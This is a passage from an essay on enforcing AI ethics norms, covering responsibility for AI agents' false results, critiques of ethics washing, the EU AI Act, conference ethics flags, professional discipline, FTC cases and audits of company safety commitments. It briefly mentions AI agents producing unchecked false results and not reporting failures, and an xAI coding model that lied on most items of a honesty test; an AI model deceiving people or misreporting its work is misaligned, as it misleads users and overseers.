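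It makes little sense to assign the duty to the agent itself. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a definition of moral agency that requires free choice, deliberation and an understanding of moral rules, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever meet it. They also cite a proposal to separate accountability, which applies to the source of an action, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions. On that view, an agent could be accountable for a false result without being to blame for it. This distinction helps investigators trace what went wrong, but an agent has no salary, licence or reputation to lose, so penalizing it would deter nobody.

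The duty therefore has to fall on people, most obviously the researcher who assigned the task. That is fair if she chose the task, could see what the agent was doing and had time to check it. Otherwise she may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a system who takes the blame for it despite having little control over it. Gao and colleagues see this risk in the coding files, where developers often require a person to approve an action but rarely ask anyone to examine the result.

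A laboratory could divide responsibility according to what each person controls. The researcher would be responsible for the task she set and for checking a sample of the results. The team that trained the model would be responsible for whether the model refuses openly and reports its failures. Whoever decides how many agents one person supervises would be responsible for the work that nobody had time to read. If a director gives one researcher fifty agents to run overnight and nobody notices a false result the next morning, the director should be the first to explain why.

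## Making the norms binding: law, money, publication and professional discipline

A laboratory can decide who is responsible for its AI agents' mistakes, but the decision has little effect if nobody can penalise the people who ignore it. Several critics argue that AI ethics as a whole has this problem, and they are mostly right about the principles that companies write for themselves. But governments, funders, conferences and employers can penalise breaches of norms that others wrote, and each has sometimes done so.

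### Why AI is harder to discipline than medicine

By 2019 many statements of AI ethics had principles close to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. But developers in private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. If a bank's interests conflict with those of a loan applicant, the person building the bank's model has no professional obligation to take the applicant's side.

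Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, and its current code covers many practices in detail. AI developers, by contrast, come from several disciplines with different habits, and often never meet the people their systems affect. Mittelstadt cites evidence that this distance makes unethical behaviour more likely.

Doctors can draw on tested methods for putting ethical principles into practice. Hospitals use ethics committees, professional boards and records of earlier cases to work out what respecting a patient's wishes requires on the ward. Similar methods exist for software design, but researchers have mostly studied them in universities, where delays for ethical discussion don't lose sales.

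Patients can sue doctors for malpractice, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. Someone who builds a harmful AI system may break a data protection law, but no board can stop her from building another.

Accountability seems to matter most of the four differences. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with a shared aim, yet the study lasted forty years. The difference in accountability has also narrowed the most since 2019, because legislatures can create penalties much faster than a profession can build up a history.

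### Ethics as a substitute for law

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and concluded that they usually have no effect on developers' decisions. People who ignore them risk a worse reputation or exclusion from a professional body, but Hagendorff considers both threats weak. He thinks companies like guidelines partly because of this weakness, and because they can cite them as evidence that legislators don't need to act. None of the 21 documents discussed the industry's funding of AI research.

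In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, because a company can define "fairness" to suit a product it has already designed; isolated, because the industry and most computing degrees largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He argues that they also do harm by taking up money and attention that could go to audits and to the people AI systems hurt.

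Both critics are describing ethics washing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, judge it by whether a company's actions match its promises, because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends. By this test, a company that promises nothing can't be guilty of ethics washing, however badly it behaves.

Biddle et al. suggest judging a company's ethics office by its power over other departments. An office has power if it helps the company deal with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is central enough that closing it would disrupt everyone else's work. Google's short-lived advisory council fails this test, since the company carried on as before without it.

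Governments face the same charge. When the European Commission planned its ethics guidelines for AI, it said it would base them on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, asked why the Commission didn't simply enforce the Charter. He argued that voluntary guidelines would turn existing rights into "potential" rights, which the Commission would enforce only if companies violated them often and publicly enough.

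The Commission appointed 52 experts to write the guidelines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that industry representatives in the group got the "red lines" removed, the principles that were supposed to be non-negotiable. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly complained of "ethical white-washing" and, in a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2019), accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time". The guidelines came out in April 2019, almost six years before the EU's first legal prohibitions on AI practices, including social scoring, began to apply in February 2025.

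Wagner offers six tests to distinguish serious commitments from ethics washing. An organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of standards, avoid using ethics to replace rights, and state what happens if its commitments conflict with the law. Independent oversight is probably the hardest for a company to fake, because it requires giving someone else access to its records.

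### The defence of guidelines

Lundgren (2023) replies in *In defense of ethical guidelines* that Munn chose weak examples. Some guidelines contain dozens of detailed requirements. A guideline can also be useful without defining fairness for every case, because it can require developers to choose a measure of fairness, test their system against it and tell people which one they chose.

Lundgren accepts that guidelines can't enforce themselves, but doesn't consider this a fault in the guidelines. A law can require companies to follow them. A company can also make a legally binding announcement that it follows a particular guideline, so that it becomes liable if it doesn't. Or it can certify its own products, as manufacturers do with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European standards. But the CE mark works only if regulators check some of the products and remove those that don't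 comply from the market.

His best argument is that soft law prepares binding law. Engineers' associations turn guidelines into technical standards, which legislators can then refer to. American research ethics developed similarly, with the Common Rule coming twelve years after the Belmont Report's principles. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also draws on the guidelines that disappointed Metzinger. But this sequence doesn't prove the guidelines helped, since legislators might have acted sooner without them. Laws can also leave soft law voluntary, as in South Korea.

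Hagendorff's claim that guidelines delay law is just as hard to prove. One reasonable test of a company's sincerity is how its lobbyists respond when a legislature proposes to make its own principles compulsory.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it. People need ethics to judge whether a policy is right, whether it comes from a regulator or from the company itself. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that people who blame AI can hide their own responsibility for the values and behaviour it embodies. Both points help explain why enforcement isn't enough, since a regulator with large fines and bad rules can do a great deal of damage.

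### Who can impose a penalty

| Means | Who applies it | What the offender can lose | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Regulators and courts | Money or access to a market | People whose work the law exempts; companies with nothing to seize |
| Grant conditions | Funders | Present and future grants | Anyone with other money |
| Conference and journal rules | Programme chairs and editors | A publication | Anyone who doesn't need to publish |
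| Professional discipline | Professional bodies | Membership, or a licence where one exists | Non-members |
| Employment | Employers, and courts if an employer retaliates | A job, or compensation paid to a whistleblower | The managers who set the policy |
| Public procurement | Government buyers | A contract | Companies that don't sell to governments |
| Consumer protection | Consumer regulators | A product built on deception | Companies that promise little |

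### Statute: the EU's AI Act in late 2026

The EU has the most developed binding rules, but many of them don't apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus were in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: duties began for companies that supply general-purpose models, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for a year.
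- 2 August 2026: the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over those companies.
- 2 December 2026: the EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market before August also had to start marking the output as artificial.
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring.
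- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The dates for high-risk systems come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The deadline for marking older systems' output comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also evaluate models before their release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. This limit is proportionally much harsher for small companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover,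 while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15%.

The European Commission says it prefers technical discussions with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model developer under the Act.

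That is too little time to conclude that the law is weak. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers in 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

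Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to examine models from companies that employ thousands.

The new ban on sexual images shows that legislators can move quickly when the harm is easy to see. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the platform law after manipulated sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The AI Act's own ban followed within eleven months. The harm from a biased hiring system is harder to see, and people rejected by such systems will wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections.

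The effect of a fine also depends on whether the regulator can enforce it. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Authorities elsewhere in Europe had already fined the company, but it had kept its database.

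China's rules on AI ethics review have a different weakness, since they rely on penalties in other laws.

### Grants

A funder doesn't need to find an offender's assets, because it already controls the money. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the federal office that oversees research on human subjects suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Most of the affected researchers had nothing to do with the asthma study. The suspension was hard on them, but it gave every department a reason to care whether the others followed the rules.

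AI funders could do the same, and Stanford already withholds some grants until the researchers complete an ethics review. Funders could also withdraw computing time, which a university group that depends on a public supercomputer would probably feel as much as the loss of a grant. None of this affects a company that trains models on its own chips.

### Conferences and journals

AI researchers need papers at a few selective conferences to get jobs and promotions, so the programme chairs of those conferences have more power over them than any professional society does. At NeurIPS, a reviewer who notices an ethical problem can raise an ethics flag on the submission. People with relevant expertise then write a separate ethics review, and the authors can respond. The programme chairs make the decision and are not bound by the ethics reviewers' advice.

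NeurIPS published its first ethics guidelines in 2021, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers that year on the condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

Conditional acceptance is probably a more effective sanction than rejection. Researchers who are one revision away from publication have a strong reason to remove people's names from a dataset, for example. If their paper is rejected, they can send it to the next conference, where the new reviewers may never hear of the problem.

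ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, lets reviewers flag a paper for ethics review and lists six categories of concern. It publishes all submissions and their reviews after the decisions, so anyone can look up a flagged paper. In 2023 the organisers reported screening 190 flagged papers. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Submissions also grew a great deal in those years, so reviewers haven't necessarily become ten times more concerned about ethics.

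About three-quarters of the papers flagged at ICLR were rejected or withdrawn. The flags may not be the reason, because the conference rejects most submissions anyway. Nishi and colleagues found that the research in question was unchanged in most of the flagged papers they traced to a later version. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider the problem without seeing the previous reviewers' verdict. This would stop authors from evading a flag simply by resubmitting, provided that conferences check whether they are telling the truth.

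Journals have a similar power. In 2020 more than a thousand academics objected to a planned paper from Harrisburg University on software that supposedly predicted criminality from a photograph of a face. The publisher, Springer Nature, said it had rejected the paper during peer review.

Editors and programme chairs usually see research only after it is finished. They can reject it, but they can't recover scraped photographs or stop researchers from posting the paper and code online. They also have no power over a company that keeps its research secret, so strict rules could encourage companies to publish less.

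### Professional discipline

The ACM can expel a member who violates its Code. The member could no longer list the membership on a CV and would lose some discounts, but could keep writing the same software for the same employer. Mittelstadt points out that expulsion threatens a person's livelihood only in professions that require a licence. The ACM doesn't appear to have publicly expelled anyone over an AI system.

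Lawyers risk much more serious professional discipline, even when the misconduct involves AI. In 2023 a lawyer in Colorado filed a motion that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, then blamed an intern when the judge asked about them. A disciplinary judge suspended him, and he had to stop practising for 90 days. The suspension was effective because the state forbids anyone to practise law without a licence. Professional bodies in medicine and law rely on the government to enforce their discipline in this way.

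*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes a professional code for AI modelled on medicine's. It stresses that medical codes don't depend on national legislation, which differs from country to country. This independence would help developers in different countries agree on standards. But the code would also have no licence behind it, so developers who broke it couldn't lose the right to practise, the penalty that gives medical discipline its force.

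Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems such as face recognition for the police. Deciding who needs a licence is difficult because hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and some may be volunteers in other countries who don't know how the police will use their code. A more practical version would require one licensed person to approve each high-risk system before release, much as a structural engineer approves the plans for a bridge, and would give that person the power to refuse.

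### Employers and whistleblowers

Employers can impose the most immediate penalty. In 2015 a team at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, used extra accounts to test its image-recognition system far more often than the ImageNet competition's rules allowed. The organisers barred Baidu from the competition for a year, and the company fired the team's leader.

Baidu enforced a research norm, but only after the breach had become an international embarrassment. Employers can use the same power against people who defend the norms. Biddle and colleagues cite reports that AI companies have fired prominent researchers who warned about bias, and whole teams that studied AI's effects on society. Mittelstadt wants more attention paid to such companies and their business models, because a code for individuals blames employees who have little control over either.

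Whistleblower laws penalize employers for retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks.

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reveals that her company has broken its own voluntary principles may lose her job without any legal remedy. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that this protection is inadequate because many of the risks are not yet regulated. Their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

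### Government buyers

A government doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy AI that doesn't meet its ethical requirements. In February 2022 the US tax agency abandoned a plan to make people use face recognition from a company called ID.me to open their online tax accounts. Members of Congress had objected to the privacy risks and possible racial bias. ID.me kept its government business but had to offer people other ways to prove their identity.

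Procurement works best when the government is a large customer and can buy from someone else. It has little effect on a company that earns its money from advertising.

Buyers can also penalise a company for having ethical limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Procurement makes AI more ethical only if the buyer's requirements are good.

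### False promises

Companies don't have to publish ethical principles, but many countries prohibit them from deceiving their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company's deceptive claims even if no law required the company to make them.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum delete the photographs and the models it had built with them. The company paid no fine, but having to delete a model can be a harsher penalty than a small fine because the company loses what it gained from the deception.

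An ethical norm that a company adopts voluntarily for marketing can become a basis for government action. In 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its advertised claim that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Under the settlement, the company must test such claims properly before making them.

The law can hold a company to its public promises only if they are specific. It is possible to prove that a company kept photographs it said it had deleted, but nobody can prove that it doesn't "value fairness". A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a company to promise less, or more vaguely. California's 2026 law partly solves this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and banning them from misleading the public about whether they follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which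 is small for companies of that size.

### How Google changed its principles

Consumer law also allows a company to withdraw a promise openly. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The company listed four kinds of AI it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

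The list was unusually specific for a corporate document, and employees could use it to challenge a proposed contract. In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. The new version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It still commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

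Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security.

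A company that refuses all military work leaves it to others, who may be less careful, and a democratic country has legitimate uses for AI in its defence. These reasons support replacing the ban on weapons with narrower conditions, such as which governments Google would supply and what human control it would require. But they don't explain why Google removed the ban without publishing such conditions.

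Google didn't need anyone's permission to make the change, and it faced no penalty. An employee who had joined because of the 2018 list couldn't sue to restore it. If Google had written the limits into contracts with an outside body, that body could at least have demanded compensation. Companies could take the simpler precaution of promising a year's public notice before weakening a principle, to give staff and customers time to object or leave. But a company could withdraw that promise too, unless it was in a contract.

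### Human rights law as a firmer basis

Companies cannot rewrite human rights law. Governments have accepted it in treaties, courts in many countries apply it, and people whose rights a government violates can often claim a remedy. Wagner therefore objected to turning human rights law into voluntary guidance.

Courts can restrict a government's use of automated systems without a law about AI or an agreed definition of algorithmic transparency, as a Dutch case shows. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Campaigners sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government stopped using the system.

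The United Nations has been working out what existing rights require of AI. Its human rights office published a report on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report centres on human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible violations, preventing them and remedying those that occur. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* explains that governments' duties apply when they develop, buy, sell or use AI, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses.

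On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Thirteen countries sponsored the text, which confirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. The Council calls on governments to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to deal with its harmful effects, and it supports impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, who summarises the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

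Council resolutions are soft law, so this one creates no new binding duty for developers. However, a judge or legislator can cite it as evidence that governments agree existing binding duties cover AI.

Human rights are also somewhat vague, like ethical principles. Courts have to balance privacy against security, much as developers do, but courts publish their reasons and can issue binding orders. Most human rights treaties bind governments rather than companies, and the UN's principles for businesses are voluntary. A researcher who builds a discriminatory model in a private laboratory therefore violates no treaty. Her government may have a duty to protect people from the model, but to do so it needs an ordinary law with a regulator and a penalty.

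The countries with the leading AI companies have also ratified different human rights treaties. The United States has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. An American who loses a job to a faulty algorithm, or a Chinese citizen censored by an algorithm, would do better to look for a domestic law that covers the case than to rely on these covenants.

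## Measuring whether the norms change conduct

A penalty gives people a reason to follow a norm, but someone still has to check whether they do. Suppose a company that sells hiring software adopts a rule that its models must not wrongly reject disabled applicants more often than others. The table lists five outcomes a researcher could measure, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Outcome | Evidence that the rule works | Why the next outcome may not follow |
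|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Developers can describe the rule | They think it applies to another team |
| Stated intention | They say they would delay a release that broke it | The release is due on Friday and their manager objects |
| Documents | The model's documentation has a section on disability | The section describes a test that nobody ran |
| Methods | Developers run the test and retrain the model | The test includes too few disabled people to reveal the problem |
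| Harm | The model wrongly rejects fewer disabled applicants | |

Most studies of AI ethics measure only awareness, intentions or documents, because a questionnaire takes a few weeks, while a study of harm may take years and need data that the company doesn't share. Readers can then easily mistake progress on one outcome, such as awareness, for progress on another, such as conduct. For example, 58% of researchers told the organisers of Stanford's ethics review that it had influenced their projects' design, but nobody had compared the designs.

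Researchers also need a comparison, because the hiring company may have started its tests at a large customer's request and would have done so even without the rule. The most reliable way to separate the two causes is to assign the norm at random, as medical researchers do with new drugs, but hardly anyone in AI ethics has done this.

### An experiment on the ACM Code

An early exception is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. Each participant read 11 short cases and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven cases came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an older study of business students.

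The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the ACM Code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 cases, among either students or professionals. The headline of the university's announcement, *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (NC State), overstates this result, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

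The size of the groups gives a rough idea of what the experiment could have detected. If half of the people without the Code choose a certain action, the smallest difference that a study will detect four times out of five is about

d = 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and 2.8 comes from using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection.

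| Participants | Saw the Code | Did not | Smallest difference the study would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 34 | 35 percentage points |
| Professionals | 49 | 56 | 27 percentage points |
| Both together | 78 | 90 | 22 percentage points |

If a few minutes spent reading the Code had raised the share of professionals who chose an action from 50% to 65%, that would have been an excellent result, but the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The chance was even lower under the stricter statistical standard that the researchers rightly applied because they tested each case separately.

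One result shows why the stricter standard was necessary. In a case about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the Code (71%) chose the first action, compared with 28 of the 56 without it (50%). This gap would have been significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.02). But across 11 tests, the probability of at least one gap this large appearing by chance is about one in five, and students' answers to the same case hardly differed with or without the Code.

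The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. It compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics, though many workplaces have neither. It also measured intentions rather than conduct, because the researchers had concluded from early interviews that people might not remember their ethical decisions or want to discuss them.

McNamara and colleagues found a more promising effect by accident. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013).

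Knowledge of the Volkswagen story wasn't randomly assigned, so the story may not be what made the students more cautious. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. It would be easy to test this by showing the story to a random half of a new group, and a company could add a short account of a real disaster to its training at almost no cost.

No direct replication appears to have followed. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people who had seen a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

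### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues studied what researchers did rather than what they intended. They asked whether an ethics flag at the machine-learning conference ICLR still influenced a project after the paper had failed to get in, when the reviewers no longer had power over it.

The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the papers, and 1,857 of these ended in rejection or withdrawal. The researchers then searched a public database for later versions, using titles, authors' names and key terms. The search produced 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 close matches. They read each pair of papers and kept the 446 pairs that were clearly the same project.

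For each project, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five categories.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
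| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

Authors had therefore changed the research itself in 76 cases, or 17%. For instance, some had removed people's names from a dataset, and others had introduced consent or review by an institutional review board.

The categories require judgment, because a new paragraph about consent could describe a new procedure or one that the authors had already followed but forgotten to mention. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they don't report how often two of them agreed on the same paper.

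They also read the full review histories of 25 projects. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One reviewer who raised such a concern still scored the paper higher than the other reviewers did, so the authors had more to gain from fixing its technical problems.

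The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another thought several of the reviewers' concerns were fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation, and the third compared peer review to a coin flip. Their answers fit the pattern in the papers, though three people are too few to represent the field.

The 17% could be too low for two reasons. Six of the 25 review histories concerned practices the authors had already adopted, so some papers with no change may have had nothing to fix. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers.

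Projects that authors abandoned because of a flag are missing too, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers found no later version of 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors dropped 5% of those projects for ethical reasons, that would add about 70 to the 76 that changed, and the share of projects that the flags influenced would rise to 28%.

The figure could also be too high, because there is no comparison group of similar unflagged papers. Researchers often add tests or clean their data between submissions for technical reasons. If 10% of unflagged papers with similar problems also improved, the flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points.

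Even so, the flags would look like a strong influence on research only if many projects had been abandoned. Besides having authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, the researchers suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection. They also suggest that conferences choose ethics reviewers who know the field. The early submission is probably the most useful of these, since few people will repeat a year of experiments to satisfy one reviewer. It would also be the most work for conferences that receive thousands of papers.

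### What ethics staff in companies report

Companies usually call their ethics work "responsible AI", which includes testing for bias, protecting privacy and documenting models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work, all published between 2019 and August 2025.

Awareness has grown. In the earlier studies, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work, and some believed it raised no ethical issues. In the later ones, most could explain why fairness mattered, including people with no formal ethics role. Companies have also created specialised jobs and regular fairness tests, and some now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

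Priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give ethics work less support than building and releasing AI systems. Ethics staff get too little time and money, and often must work to a schedule the product team sets. Some worry that their reviews are becoming a formality.

Deng's review also includes cases in which developers changed their methods without necessarily reducing harm. Some removed people's sex from the training data and assumed this would prevent sex discrimination, although a model can often infer a person's sex from other data. Others ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. A survey that measured only whether these teams tested for bias would have counted them all as successes.

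Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two ran a controlled experiment. People who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the interviews may exaggerate the progress. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how its industry looks, though they report many unflattering findings. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied ethics work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where a mistake could affect the most people.

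Field researchers can see things that staff don't mention in interviews. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the bigger problem was resistance from the people meant to use them. A better checklist won't help if a data scientist believes it doesn't apply to their model. The study covered one organisation and included only five formal interviews.

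### Whether companies kept their commitments

Auditors can compare a company's promises with its public record, without relying on staff. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

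The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

The auditors scored documents, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its models well and have good reasons not to describe how. The scores could also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label.

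The audit can't show what the commitments achieved, either, because it has no scores from before they were made. Every company described what its model could do, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. These results would fit companies mostly doing what suited them, but the audit can't confirm that. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they changed because of it.

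Such reports would help outside auditors only if they were public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information in private.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by weakening it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Of the existing commitments that developers changed significantly, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to less prominent documents. Developers also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half.

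Readers would have struggled to notice many of the changes. Developers' announcements gave no indication of 30% of them and mentioned only the general subject of another 34%. For example, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of double the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with one of substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Its announcement said it had sharpened its definitions.

One person, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, judged the several hundred passages behind Zhu's figures. No second person coded them independently, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, their results often differed on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 30% is more reliable than the total of 64%. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every significant change and its direction, which would make these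 judgments much easier.

A company can weaken its written commitments without behaving worse. Anthropic removed its promise to pause development from its framework in February 2026, then voluntarily postponed a training run that November. Finding out whether a company follows its framework requires examining particular decisions.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of its cases. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require extra safeguards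 for such a model, but the company replied that the wording was ambiguous.

The xAI case is easier to judge because the promise contained a number, but a strict threshold can distort the measurements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but outsiders would find it hard to check that.

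Watchdogs choose which cases to publicise, so their lists can't show how often companies keep their commitments. Regulators can still use the lists to find cases to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Unlike a watchdog, a Californian regulator could demand those assessments.

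Overall grades are less useful. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute found that four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. But the 37 indicators also include whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company that kept all its promises could still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

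### A study that could settle more

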